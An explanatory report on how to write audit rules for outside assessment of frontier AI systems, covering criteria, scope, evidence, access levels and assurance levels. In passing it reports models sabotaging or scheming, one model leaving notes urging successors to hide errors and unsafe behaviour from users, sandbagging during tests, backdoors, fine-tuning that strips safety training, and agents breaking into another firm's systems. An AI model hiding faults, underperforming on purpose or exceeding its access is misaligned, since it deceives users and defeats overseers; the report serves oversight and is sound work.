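# Audit rules for third-party assessment of AI systems: access, security, evaluation quality and reporting

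## What audit rules do, and who writes, applies and relies on them

In third-party assessment of AI, people outside a company examine its AI systems and safety practices, usually to check whether a claim the company makes about safety or security is true. Most of these companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Audit rules are the written requirements for this work. Technical experts write them to specify what an assessor must examine, what access the assessor needs, which checks to make and what to report.

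Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests of AI systems. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers typically give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned.

The people who can tell a good test of an AI system from a bad one are often not the people whose opinion others trust. Boards, insurers and regulators have long relied on auditors, who follow professional rules on independence and evidence, but few auditors have ever tested a language model. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, observes that the firms best placed to do the technical work often lack deep training in assurance (giving outsiders an independent opinion they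 can rely on), and that firms with that training often lack the technical skills. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly says that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. Brown and Desai both run firms that sell AI assurance, so they have an interest in the gap being real. People closer to the testing also describe a shortage of independent experts. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the AI companies during their career.

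The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits, which cover, among other things, the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. According to Brown, the big accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk-management process and followed its own policies. They had more trouble with the algorithms' behaviour. Hardly any criteria existed for judging it, so each firm developed its own from the text of the law.

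### The rule as an interface

An audit rule lets the assessor use an expert's judgment. It works much like a software interface, which lets one programmer use a function that another wrote without reading its code, provided both agree on the inputs and outputs. The inputs to an audit rule are access, records and test results. The assessor applies a fixed procedure to them, and the outputs are findings and a conclusion.

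Suppose a developer claims that the safeguards on its new model block at least 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack. An expert writing a rule for this claim first lists what the assessor needs: access to the same version of the model and safeguards that customers use, the full list of test requests, the record of every attempt, and the instructions for deciding whether an attempt counted as blocked. The assessor might then have to confirm that every attempt ran against that version, check the recorded outcomes against the instructions, and recount the blocked attempts. The expert also has to specify what to conclude from each possible result. If the recount gives 95% or more, the test supports the claim for requests of that kind. If a tenth of the records are missing, the assessor cannot reach a conclusion and has to report why. If the developer tested an older version, the figure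 may be accurate but is irrelevant to the claim.

An assessor with no background in cyberattacks could follow most of that, but the expert has to judge whether the test requests resemble what real attackers would try. The expert can do this beforehand or be available when the assessor reaches that step.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar set of materials: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of those people, a rubric for grading what the assessor learns, and a template for the report. The research team applied the materials to a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six practitioners about them. The early results were good, but because the team was applying its own materials, the pilots don't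 show whether an outside assessor with the same documents would reach the same findings, which is what matters most for an interface.

Rules can also be too tight. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by authors from more than two dozen organisations, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) worry that auditing will turn into a "checkbox exercise". They want a standardised process, but with auditors free to choose specific methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. These aims are in tension because assessors must be competent to make every choice the rules leave open.

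### Audit, evaluation, assessment

Anyone reading across this field will find the same words in different jobs. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power that went into training. "Evaluation" covers any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and "assessment" is the umbrella term for either or both. An audit, in their usage, is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. (They also grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust.)

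Kim and colleagues define an audit more narrowly, as an examination of a system's outputs, usually after deployment, to find failures to comply. They reserve "assurance" for a broader and more constructive examination that also covers how the system is built and continues throughout its life. They acknowledge that other researchers call both auditing.

Accountants have a third usage, which is the most helpful of the three for judging what a report is worth. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that raises other people's confidence. Those people must include someone besides the party under examination. The conclusion concerns the result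 of measuring something against stated benchmarks, called criteria. The accompanying framework warns practitioners against using the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" for other kinds of work where they could mislead readers.

AI companies and journalists do not use these terms as strictly. It is therefore safest to use "evaluation" for a test of an AI system, "assessment" for any outside examination, and "audit" for an assessment that ends in a signed conclusion on whether a stated criterion was met. The assessor is whoever applies the rules and signs the conclusion, though many sources use "auditor" or "evaluator" instead.

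### Five roles

The accounting standard separates five roles. Here they are for the developer with the 95% claim, assuming it pays one outside firm to run the test and another to give an opinion on the result.

| Role in ISAE 3000 | What this party does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The developer |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces a result | A specialist testing firm, which sends the requests and counts the blocked ones |
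| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner | The developer |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and signs a conclusion | An assurance firm |
| Intended users | Make decisions on the strength of the result | The developer's board, a bank that wants to use the model, a regulator |

One party can hold several roles. The developer may be the responsible party, measurer and engaging party, and often would be if its own staff ran the test. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The developer can be an intended user, but not the only one. If nobody else will read the report, the practitioner may still follow the standard's principles but must state that the report is for the developer's use alone.

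Under this scheme, a developer can choose and pay its own assessor. The standard relies on professional ethics and firm-level quality control to keep that assessor honest, but an AI testing group outside the accounting profession may have no comparable form of either. Joining the profession would not remove the problem, because other parts of a large firm can have commercial ties to the developer. For example, NPR reported that the consultancy Accenture, whose evaluators are embedded at Anthropic with access close to an employee's, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

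Technical experts can act as the measurer, like the testing firm in the table, or work for the practitioner. When they work for the practitioner, the IAASB requires the practitioner to judge the expert's competence and objectivity, understand enough of the expert's field, agree the scope of the work and decide whether the finished work is adequate. The partner who signs needs extensive training in assurance and enough understanding of the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion. So a well-written rule reduces what the assessor must know about AI, but the assessor still needs some knowledge of it. The IAASB (2026) has since amended its requirements on outside experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

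Whoever writes the audit rules is not one of the five. In accounting, a recognised body of experts usually publishes the criteria after an open process, and practitioners may presume that the criteria are suitable if they meet the users' needs and nothing suggests otherwise. Criteria written for a single engagement get no such presumption, so the practitioner has to do more work to establish that they are sound. Brown puts most AI criteria in this group. For now, an assessor who receives rules from a technical expert has to vet them before applying them, which requires some of the knowledge the rules were meant to supply.

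### Running a test and judging what it proves

Buck, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two activities that writers on AI auditing tend to treat as one. Fact generation is producing new information, typically by running a test. Evidence analysis is judging whether the available facts support a claim. The nonprofit METR generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and analyses evidence when it reviews a report by Anthropic on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work.

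A case reported by NPR shows the gap between a test result and a broader claim about a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release, but received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that 20 or more are often necessary. SecureBio's findings cover only four days of testing on a reduced scope. Running the test carefully can't establish whether the findings support a claim about what a determined person could get out of the model over several months. That inference is difficult even with ample time. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood Research, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

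Buck doubts that the same project, or even the same organisation, should both run tests and write the overall assessment, since the skills are plausibly very different. Buck also suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts that matter to a risk analysis and the company should report the rest, so whoever judges the whole case will be several steps removed from any particular test. On this view, there is little benefit in having the people who try to break into a developer's network work for the body that writes the overall assessment. The accounting framework gives another reason for caution. In what the IAASB calls a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring, and the IAASB counts the possibility of measuring wrongly as an additional risk. In an attestation engagement, someone else measures and the practitioner examines the result. A firm that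 designed a test is also badly placed to notice its flaws.

By contrast, Brundage and colleagues include both activities in their definition of a frontier AI audit: the auditor verifies the company's claims and also evaluates its systems and practices against standards. They argue that outsiders can learn little from what developers publish, which rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether bad results were softened or left out. An analyst who relies on the developer for every fact will miss the same information. They therefore want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria, not merely approve the company's. Audit practice supports this view. According to the IAASB, evidence that a practitioner obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained by asking, and consistent evidence from different sources is more persuasive than the same items considered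 individually. But the board also warns that an outside source who lacks knowledge of the subject may not be reliable, which would apply to an accounting firm that improvised its own hacking tests.

The two positions are closer than they look. Buck mainly objects to combining the work in one team, whereas Brundage and colleagues mainly object to conclusions that rest on the developer's word, and they expect auditors to subcontract or form consortia where they lack expertise. Existing practice is mixed. Buck classifies METR as a generator of facts, as an analyst of evidence, and, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, as both. A reasonable division of labour would have specialists run the tests and a separate assessor judge the evidence and sign, with the power to have some of the developer's tests repeated. Such re-performance is ordinary audit procedure and is much easier than inventing a test.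 Rule writers have to decide, for each claim, whether to require someone to run a test or to check whether the developer's test supports the claim, because the two tasks need different people, different access and very different amounts of time.

### The White House Accord

These choices became pressing on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary, one-page document commits each company to four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. It sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, according to the National Law Review,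 and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai concludes that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is arguably a different job from the one in the Accord, since monitoring a model means generating facts about it, while assessing whether controls work largely means analysing evidence. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, so an auditor who starts on 31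 December may have to wait a month for a standard to audit against.

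## What a set of audit rules must specify

An audit rule has nine parts: the claim, the criterion for judging it, the scope, the evidence, the access, the procedure, the treatment of missing evidence, the form of the conclusion, and the events that make the conclusion expire. NPR reported in September 2026 that outside evaluators of AI work without a uniform set of rules. For now, an expert may therefore have to define all nine parts from scratch, and may have only a line of publicity to start from. Suppose an expert has to write the rule for auditing an invented claim, "our safeguards prevent serious cyber misuse".

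### Two drafts that fail

An invented first attempt might read:

> The assessor shall obtain appropriate access to the developer's systems and confirm that the safeguards against serious cyber misuse are effective.

This leaves the assessor to guess. One firm might read the safety policy and interview its author, another might hire professional hackers for a month, and both could give a verdict of "effective". Real rules have the same fault. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it does not specify what this means in practice. Because the developer controls the model, it will probably decide how much access evaluators get if the requirement is vague.

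The expert might then overcorrect:

> The developer's model shall refuse at least 95% of the prompts in the developer's cyber-misuse test set. The assessor shall confirm the figure.

Any two assessors would now reach the same answer, but a developer could comply while its safeguards failed. If 5% of harmful prompts get through and each try is independent, an attacker who rewords a request 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes advice from November 2026 in which Anthropic warned that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message safely may fail by the fifth. A model could also score 100% by refusing every question about computer security, including those from people defending a network. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring wrongful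 refusals as well as wrongful help. The developer also owns the test set, so it can train the model on those prompts. All of this can happen without bad faith, because a team told to raise a score will usually find a way to do so.

### The parts in drafting order

Audit rules must first specify the claim being tested, because everything else depends on it. The claim must be falsifiable, and the developer must accept it in writing, or it can disown the result later. For the cyber promise, the claim must name the product and the people and attacks its safeguards should stop. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends that reports specify which claim the test setup was for. A model's performance depends partly on its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software around it), so results from a setup that imitates ordinary customers are weak evidence about determined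 attackers.

The rules must next specify a criterion that turns a word like "prevent" into something an assessor can measure. Absolute prevention is unworkable as a criterion because a single bypass refutes it and no test can establish it. The expert has to choose a tolerable rate and count in a unit that corresponds to harm, which in this case is attackers who succeed rather than prompts that get through.

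Any such number rests on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For example, a developer may assume that it has thought of the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for real ones, and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified, and they want regulators to halt development in those cases. An assessor cannot halt development, but can list each assumption with the evidence for it so that readers see where the conclusion is weakest.

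Audit rules must specify scope, because an accurate audit most easily misleads through what it leaves out. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an assessor can be right about what they examined and wrong about the company. The assessor may have seen only the best behaved of the many models a developer runs at once. The developer may change the settings around a model after the audit, for instance by adding a tool or loosening a filter. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. Or the developer may protect its public product well but its stored model weights badly, so that a thief gets the model without the safeguards. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, makes the related point that results at one level of scope may not carry over to another. It cites a randomised trial by METR in which AI tools made software development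 tasks take longer, although people had expected the reverse.

Audit rules must specify whether an audit covers a model, a product or the whole organisation, and between which dates. Testing a finished model just before release leaves out its use inside the company, which may begin long before. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A narrow audit costs much less and is still legitimate if its conclusions are limited to what it covered.

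The evidence must be the kind that would look different if the claim were false. Redwood Research applies this to alignment assessments, which test whether a model tends to act against its developer's intentions. A clean result is useful only if the tests would have caught the model if it were misaligned. Assessors can check whether the model is capable of fooling the tests, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the tests detect it. The same applies to safeguards. If testers fail to get past them, the assessor needs some reason to believe that those testers would have got past weak ones.

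Different claims need very different evidence. Testing the finished model does little to verify a claim about how a developer trained it. For such a claim, Apollo Research would look at intermediate checkpoints (saved versions of the model from partway through training), the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and how the company responded to warning signs. Once the expert has listed the evidence, the list determines what access the assessor needs and most of the procedure. The procedure also specifies who performs each step and which steps need an expert's judgment.

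Audit rules must specify how to treat missing evidence, which drafters easily forget because they picture an audit that goes well. A log may be missing because a disk filled up or because someone hid a failure, and the assessor often can't tell which. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, and they want a fair process for settling disputes about such refusals. The rules should treat accidental loss differently, usually by having someone repeat the test.

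The expert should also fix the wording of the conclusion for every possible result before anyone has results, and decide what will make that conclusion lapse. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lose its status automatically when one of them changes materially. Aviation regulators and information-security certifiers already apply versions of this principle. But AI systems change more often, and there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new audit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) retests after significant updates to a system, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), longer context windows (which let a model handle more text at once) and new tools such as web search. It also retests after outside advances, such as the discovery of new ways round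 safeguards, which a rule covering only the developer's changes would miss.

### The rule in full

Here is a complete rule for the cyber promise. The product, the numbers and the dates are all invented.

| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | The safeguards on the public version of Model M stop people with professional hacking skills from getting working help with ten listed attacks. |
| Criterion | Fewer than one in ten such people succeed within ten hours. |
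| Scope | The chat product and the programming interface, as customers had them from 1 September to 30 November 2026. Staff-only versions and theft of the model are out of scope. |
| Evidence | Full transcripts of 40 attempts, and a log of every change to the model and safeguards in the period. |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot recognise as the assessor's; a separate copy of the product in which an expert can plant a weakness; the change log. |
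| Procedure | (1) An outside expert recruits 40 testers with no ties to the developer and assigns four at random to each attack. (2) For each attack, three testers work on the public product and one on the weakened copy, using any technique they like. (3) A second expert, who does not know which version a tester used, runs the resulting code in a closed network and decides whether it works. (4) The assessor checks every transcript against the change log and counts the successes. |
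| Missing evidence | If a tester's recording fails, a new tester repeats the attempt. If the developer withholds the log or the copy without good reason, the assessor cannot report the claim as supported. |
| Conclusion | No successes in 30 on the public product, and at least seven in ten on the weakened copy: the test supports the claim. No successes in 30, but fewer than seven in ten: the test was too weak for a conclusion. One to six in 30: the test does not establish the claim. Seven or more in 30: the test contradicts the claim. |
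| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, or if anyone publishes a method that defeats them. |

The thresholds come from simple probability. If one skilled attacker in ten could get through, the chance that 30 in a row would fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 failures are fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. At the same true rate, seven or more successes would occur less than 3% of the time. One to six successes are inconclusive, and the developer bears the consequence because it made the claim.

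Spreading the testers evenly across attacks also keeps the average from hiding a failure against one of them. If a safeguard failed completely against one attack and held against the other nine, only one tester in ten would get through overall, but the assessor would see that all three testers using that attack had succeeded. The testers also try a weakened copy of the product because even competent hackers may not know how to get round an AI system's safeguards. If they cannot find a weakness in the copy, their failure on the real product is little evidence that its safeguards work.

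The rule still has limitations. Its arithmetic assumes that the testers resemble real attackers and do not share tricks, and an expert has to judge whether the planted weakness is realistic or far too easy to find. The criterion is also lenient. A true success rate of 5% would satisfy it, which could mean hundreds of successful attackers if thousands tried. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage the ten attacks could do. An assessor can apply the threshold without knowing the potential damage, but someone has to justify the threshold.

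### Rules for assessors, rules for claims and levels of confidence

Three existing sets of rules fill in different parts of this form. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, mostly governs the assessor's conduct and relations with the developer. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published how it applies the five headings. Under access, SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, and also asks for versions without safety filters. It takes no funding that depends on results and discloses any funding it does take. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. Its reports give the settings and length of access behind each result. Developers can ask it to redact confidential information but not unfavourable findings.

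SecureBio adds practices of its own, several of which would help with the 95% draft. It keeps a private set of test tasks and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on tasks others have seen. It hides marker text in its evaluations so it can tell if they leak. It also gives developers only summary scores, which makes it hard for them to train for particular tasks.

None of this defines what would count as a pass. Two evaluators could follow AEF-1, test the same model for different things and reach opposite conclusions about its safety. When SecureBio applies the standard, it discloses inadequate access in its public report but can still reach a conclusion. That is honest, but readers have to judge for themselves how much weight to give a rushed test.

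Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), starts from the developer's safety claims instead. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors working inside a developer should verify or falsify that developer's own safety claims, and calls the principles a minimal starting point. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which Apollo Research published a day later, lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. All four concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) show no sign of a tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during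 internal use, and that the company would notice a model reasoning about it.

In November, OpenAI agreed to let a team of six from Apollo assess these claims over four months. The wording had shifted slightly by then, judging by the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo's October text required strong tests to suggest that the model "does not have a propensity for subversion", while OpenAI's version requires that they "do not elicit subversion". OpenAI's version is easier to check because it concerns only what happened in the tests, but people worry about what the model is disposed to do elsewhere. The October text also said subversive reasoning "would be detected", which became "would be detectable" in November, and a company can fail to detect something detectable if nobody is looking. The changes may be mere paraphrase, but an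 assessor would still need to know which version to apply.

The four claims also need criteria. They don't specify how strong "strong" tests must be, or how many internal records someone has to search before concluding that no model attempted subversion. One confirmed attempt would refute that claim, but no finite search can fully confirm it. The definition of subversion matters just as much. OpenAI has published findings that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's conclusions on training could depend on whether this counts as an attempt to undermine a successor's alignment or as a bad habit that the model picked up because concealment scored well.

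The pilot's terms are more definite on scope and missing evidence. UA.News reports that access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but not because it looks bad. If OpenAI declines to formally confirm something an employee has told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

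The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues add a grade for how much confidence a conclusion deserves. At AAL-1 the assessor takes the company's statements largely at face value. By AAL-4 the assessor assumes the company has ample resources and is actively trying to cheat. The table gives the proposal's examples of what an assessor could conclude at each level, with its very rough estimates of readiness (as of January 2026) and cost.

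| Level and duration | What the assessor could conclude | What could still go unnoticed | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practice that departs from the documents, any deliberate concealment | Achievable; early pilots done | $300,000–$600,000 |
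| AAL-2, months at least | The assessor reproduced the company's own capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this deployment | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, several years | No secret training runs above an agreed size took place | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027, with major investment | Several million dollars a year |
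| AAL-4, continuous | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with major investment | Several million dollars a year |

In January, then, only AAL-1 was feasible. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible for now. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in its length and its access to training data and unreleased models. It falls well short of AAL-3, where the assessor can examine any area of concern, because OpenAI and Apollo have fixed the subjects in advance and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to.

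The levels are most useful for limiting how auditors word their conclusions. The sample cyber rule needs AAL-1 access plus a few extras, and a clean result would not cover a staff-only version of the model that the developer had chosen not to disclose. The levels include no criteria for any particular claim, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists for frontier AI.

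### How much detail to fix

A rule can specify the outcome and leave the assessor to decide how to test for it, or it can prescribe the procedure step by step. NIST, the American standards agency, leans towards the first approach in its outline for a standard on AI testing. It aims to provide a framework that helps people design tests for their own systems, and does not expect to recommend specific methods because they are changing so fast.

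That freedom is a problem because small choices of method can change results. According to Anthropic's November advice, as reported by Ryan, scores can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even with the order of the answer options. Two assessors who choose their own methods could therefore give the same model different scores, and a reader comparing two developers could not tell whether the models differed or only the tests. A developer could also pick the assessor with the most lenient method. The Digital Services Act audits illustrate the risk, because each accounting firm had to devise its own criteria for judging algorithms.

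Detailed procedures avoid much of this, but they go out of date. A list of attack prompts written in January may be obsolete by June, and a developer who knows the list can prepare for it. An assessor may also assume that completing every step is enough, and not look for problems the steps miss. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process but a free choice of methods. As a safeguard, they suggest pre-registration, in which the assessor writes down the questions, measures and thresholds before seeing any results. This stops the assessor from changing them afterwards, but it does not make results comparable between assessors.

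Chen and colleagues argue that when evaluators with different approaches agree, their results deserve more confidence, and when they disagree, they may discover that a definition was vague or a finding limited. This is a good argument for having several assessors, but a weaker defence of loose rules where a developer hires only one, which is all the White House Accord requires.

For most claims, a rule should fix the parts that give the result its meaning and leave open the parts that will become outdated fastest. In the sample rule, the expert prescribes the list of attacks, the hours, the number of testers, the count and the thresholds, while the testers choose their own techniques. The weakened copy provides a check on whichever techniques they choose, and the expert can plant a subtler weakness next year without rewriting anything else. Results will still be somewhat less consistent,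 because one assessor may recruit better testers than another. Having a second assessor run the same rule would show how much less, but would take up to 400 more hours of skilled hackers' time.

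## Access to the model: how much, and for which question

The sample cyber rule needed little more than ordinary customer accounts and a weakened copy of the product, because its claim was about what customers can make the product do. An assessor needs deeper access to check claims about things no customer sees, such as what the model could do with its safeguards off, or whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. The developer will want to know why that access is needed.

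A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which govern the calculation. Each layer also produces temporary numbers, called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one, and the calculation starts again. Each kind of access lets an assessor observe this process at a different point, or change it.

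### What each kind of access reveals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only query a model can find faults but cannot rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

Access to output probabilities lets an assessor measure rare behaviour with far fewer runs. Suppose a model gives one particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries. An assessor who sees only the replies needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the assessor can also see the probability of each token in that answer, they can multiply these to get the answer's probability from a single run. This works only for wordings the assessor has thought of, and a harmful answer can usually be worded in many ways.

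Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This raw reasoning helps an assessor distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging). In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's model o3 and warned that its own setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning.

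Developers can also give assessors a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Assessors can test such versions to estimate the most that someone who steals the model or gets past its safeguards could obtain from it, and test the public version to estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards on. Uuk wants the European Commission to have access to both kinds of version when it evaluates models under the EU's AI Act.

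A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training. An assessor with fine-tuning access can therefore check whether a model that refuses still has the ability. This check matters most where customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

An assessor with access to a model's activations can train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a concept inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. An assessor who can only query the model has to look for pandering in its replies. If no probe could predict from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics.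 Gradients, which measure how the output would change with small changes to the input or the weights, allow software to search for prompts that break the safeguards. Many of these prompts look like gibberish, so human testers would be unlikely to find them.

Earlier training checkpoints let the assessor compare the model before and after a change. If a developer reports that it trained away an unwanted behavior, the assessor can run the same tests on both versions and see what changed.

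The usual labels for these kinds of access do not have fixed meanings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count reasoning traces, checkpoints and helpful-only versions as black-box access, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data as grey-box. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions, with no view of the model's internals. Rules should list the specific items a developer must provide, because a developer that promised "grey-box access" could otherwise meet that promise by providing only logs.

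### Time, computing power and help

The right kind of access is little use to an assessor who runs out of time or queries. Suppose a rule calls for 3,000 attempts at a task that takes an AI agent 20 minutes, for a total of 1,000 hours of running time. The assessor can finish within a day if the developer allows 50 attempts at once, but needs more than eight days of continuous running if it allows only five. The rule should set the query limit and specify who pays for the computing.

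Assessors who fine-tune a large model also need engineering help, which is easy to overlook. Developers may have spent weeks or months adjusting the code and settings, and an assessor who starts from scratch could waste most of the available time. A poor result might then reflect bad settings rather than a safe model. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers share their own code and documentation.

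The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers also had only six days to investigate and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. During a 20-day evaluation before a release, however, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one it launches.

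The European Commission's draft regulation of March 2026 would give the Commission broad access to models, but Uuk notes that it does not address how long an evaluation should last. The Commission would be entitled to model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. It could also make developers turn off any logging that tracks its tests.

### Three access levels

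Charnock and colleagues distinguish between time, access to the model and information about the model, then combine them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Model access | Information | Business days | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, the model's tools, topics in or out of the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
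| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, the filters' responses | Methods behind internal tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective, the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on staff access | More than 20 | Step changes in capability, where the release decision depends on the results |

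They match the levels to the Code of Practice's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They consider AL1 the minimum the Code requires for frontier models and AL2 clearly within developers' reach. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Their levels describe what the assessor receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade the conclusion.

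The levels are more useful for describing an audit than for specifying one, because they bundle things that testing a given claim may not require. An assessor who wants activations to look for deception may not need a breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues themselves recommend treating the taxonomy as a menu.

### The case against queries alone

As of 2024, voluntary outside audits of the leading proprietary models had used queries and limited documentation, as far as the public knew. Casper and colleagues argued that year that queries are unreliable for finding rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. They also observed that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. For example, researchers built some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model. Casper and colleagues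 also warned that a weak audit can be worse than none if it gives people false confidence in a system.

They concede that human testers using only prompts do well against language models and that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect. Their case is strongest for claims about the worst a model could do and much weaker for claims about its everyday outputs.

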